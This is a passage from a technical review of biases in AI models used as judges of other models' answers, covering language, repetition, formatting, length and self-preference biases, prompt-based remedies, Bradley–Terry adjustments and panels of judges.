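The researchers then mixed the languages, so that one answer was in English and the other was not. Each question appeared both with the correct answer in English and with the incorrect answer in English. They defined the preference for English as

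accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

On this measure of language bias, a judge that attends only to correctness scores 0. A judge that always picks English scores 1, because it is right whenever the English answer is correct and wrong whenever the other answer is. This design separates bias from quality better than most, because the correct answer appears in each language equally often and an answer key determines which answer is correct.

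Most of the judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. This may not be a bias in judging helpfulness, since someone who asks in English may be unable to read a Yoruba answer, even a correct one. Questions in the other language are a stronger test of bias, and the results for those were mixed. Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained to judge in several languages, nearly always favoured the language of the question. M-Prometheus's preference is arguably what a reader would want, but the model fails as a judge of correctness.

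Familiarity explains only some of this. In tests with Chinese and English answers, the correlation between M-Prometheus's preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

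### What decides the verdict when both answers are right?

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) examined how judges choose between two answers when both are right or both are wrong, which was the case in almost 58% of their pairs. They took five benchmarks with known answers, had 10 to 27 models answer each one in free text, and gave pairs of these answers to a judge without a reference answer.

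In many of these pairs, one answer had a fault that the researchers call echo, where the model kept going after its final answer and repeated a sentence or even the whole question and answer. To test whether echo affects the verdict, they added three such repetitions to one answer in each of 500 pairs. Their judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time before the change, 29% when A contained the repetitions and 81% when B did.

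When exactly one answer was correct, moving the repetition from B to A lowered A's chances by only 7 points, compared with 52 in the main test. The effect is clearly much smaller on such pairs. Remeli and Hardt say it disappears, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 6, so a moderate effect is still possible.

Most readers would presumably also choose the answer without repetition, though the study didn't test this. o3's preference is probably sound as a judgment of helpfulness. It is a bias only because o3 was asked which answer was more likely to be correct.

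Surprisingly, these preferences did little harm to the model rankings. On four of the five benchmarks, the Bradley–Terry ranking from the small judge gpt-oss-20b ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the accuracy ranking. Models that repeat themselves tend to be less accurate, so penalising repetition often favoured the better model, but because it repeated itself less rather than because it was more accurate.

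The researchers also tried to remove the influence of style and self-preference by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + w·x)))

Here x contains the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. It can also include whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. The weights w measure how strongly each feature affects the verdict. Estimating the weights together with the scores changed the rankings only slightly.

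This is reassuring for leaderboards of factual accuracy, but less so for rankings of hints. When one answer is wrong, the judge can act on the error, which matters more than style. Two true hints for tungsten are always like a pair of correct answers, with no error to act on. A ranking of five hints also uses far fewer verdicts, so accidental preferences are less likely to average out.

### Do references, better prompts or larger models reduce these biases?

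Few studies have measured this directly. The table shows what the evidence above supports.

| Bias | Reference answer | Reworded prompt | Larger or stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | No direct measurement | Step-by-step reasoning reduced it for two judges | No sign of a reduction |
| Length | No direct measurement | Reasoning mostly increased the lean | No clear pattern |
| Self-preference | No direct measurement | Separate verdicts on five qualities reduced it | No clear pattern |
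| Language | Not tested | Not tested | No clear evidence |
| Repetition | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Some indirect evidence suggests that references help, since they improved accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse response often has the more attractive style. The repetition test also suggests that style matters less once a judge can tell that only one answer is correct. But a reference can't settle a choice between two correct candidates, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that a reference written by the judge itself may increase self-preference.

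The evidence on model size comes from models that also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Markdown about as much as the cheaper Flash did. Gemma 3 27B showed slightly less self-preference than the 12B version, but the difference was within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference.

Soumik's study compares the most prompts, with nine strategies including a plain baseline prompt. The table shows agreement with the labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs. "Reasoning" means the judge works step by step before giving its verdict. "Combined" adds a rubric to the reasoning and runs each pair in both orders, counting a tie if the verdicts differ.

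| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar, plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

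Soumik compared four remedies with the plain prompt on MT-Bench for each of five judges, making 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The difference between the combined prompt and the plain prompt remained significant for Claude and Flash.

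The paper counts a third result, reasoning for Claude, as significant in its abstract but not in its discussion, because it uses two statistical tests that disagree. The result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. A regression that allows for differences between questions gives 0.0009, but McNemar's test gives 0.004, which is too high.

The remedies that improved agreement with people in these tests did not necessarily reduce bias. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but Claude's Markdown score also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and the average length score of the five judges rose from 0.18 to 0.33. If the people who labelled MT-Bench also like longer, formatted answers, a judge can agree with them more by favouring such answers more strongly.

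Ties also explain some of the improvement. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Flash called 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined one. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so the additional ties count as errors there, and the combined prompt made three of the five judges worse.

Reasoning alone reduced the Markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, both still well above the human figure. Soumik recommends giving both answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Removing the formatting is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore it, but it also removes any real benefit to the reader.

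To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose between the two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across four of the more biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three fell by less than 20% on average. Asking for an explanation before a single verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. The paper describes its original prompt in one place as a pairwise choice and in another as scoring each answer separately, so some of the improvement may come from the change of format.

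### Why does a shared bias survive a panel of judges?

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose n judges compare two equally good answers, one of them in Markdown. Each judge's lean towards Markdown is a shared amount c plus an individual error e, and the errors average zero across judges. The panel's average lean is

c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

Adding independent judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves c unchanged.

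Majority voting can increase the bias toward Markdown. If Soumik's five judges never called ties, their scores would mean that they choose Markdown 88%, 86%, 84%, 70% and 55% of the time, an average of 77%. If they also voted independently on each pair, a majority would choose Markdown 92% of the time, more often than the most biased judge does alone.

Panels are better suited to reducing self-preference, because each judge favours a different model's answers. If one judge in five leans towards its own answers and the other four are neutral, averaging cuts the bias to a fifth. The reduction would be smaller if the other judges came from the same family and shared its style. Length bias falls in between, because Llama and Gemini leaned towards longer answers while Claude and GPT-4o did not.

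In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues adjust pairwise judges to bring them closer to their consensus, without using human labels. This reduces disagreement among the judges, and it should improve accuracy when their biases point in different directions. If the judges share a bias, though, the consensus is biased too, and moving a judge like GPT-4o towards it would make that judge agree less with people.

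Detecting a bias that all the judges in a panel share requires outside evidence, such as human verdicts. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used five human-labelled datasets to estimate and correct each judge's bias. The largest error in its estimates of model quality fell to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model panel. The project appears to concern pointwise judging, but a similar correction is possible for pairs. A researcher could fit Remeli and Hardt's extended Bradley–Terry model once to the judge's verdicts and once to human verdicts on the same pairs, then subtract the human weight for length from the judge's weight. This would remove only the judge's excess preference for length, whereas setting its weight to zero would also remove the preference that human readers share.
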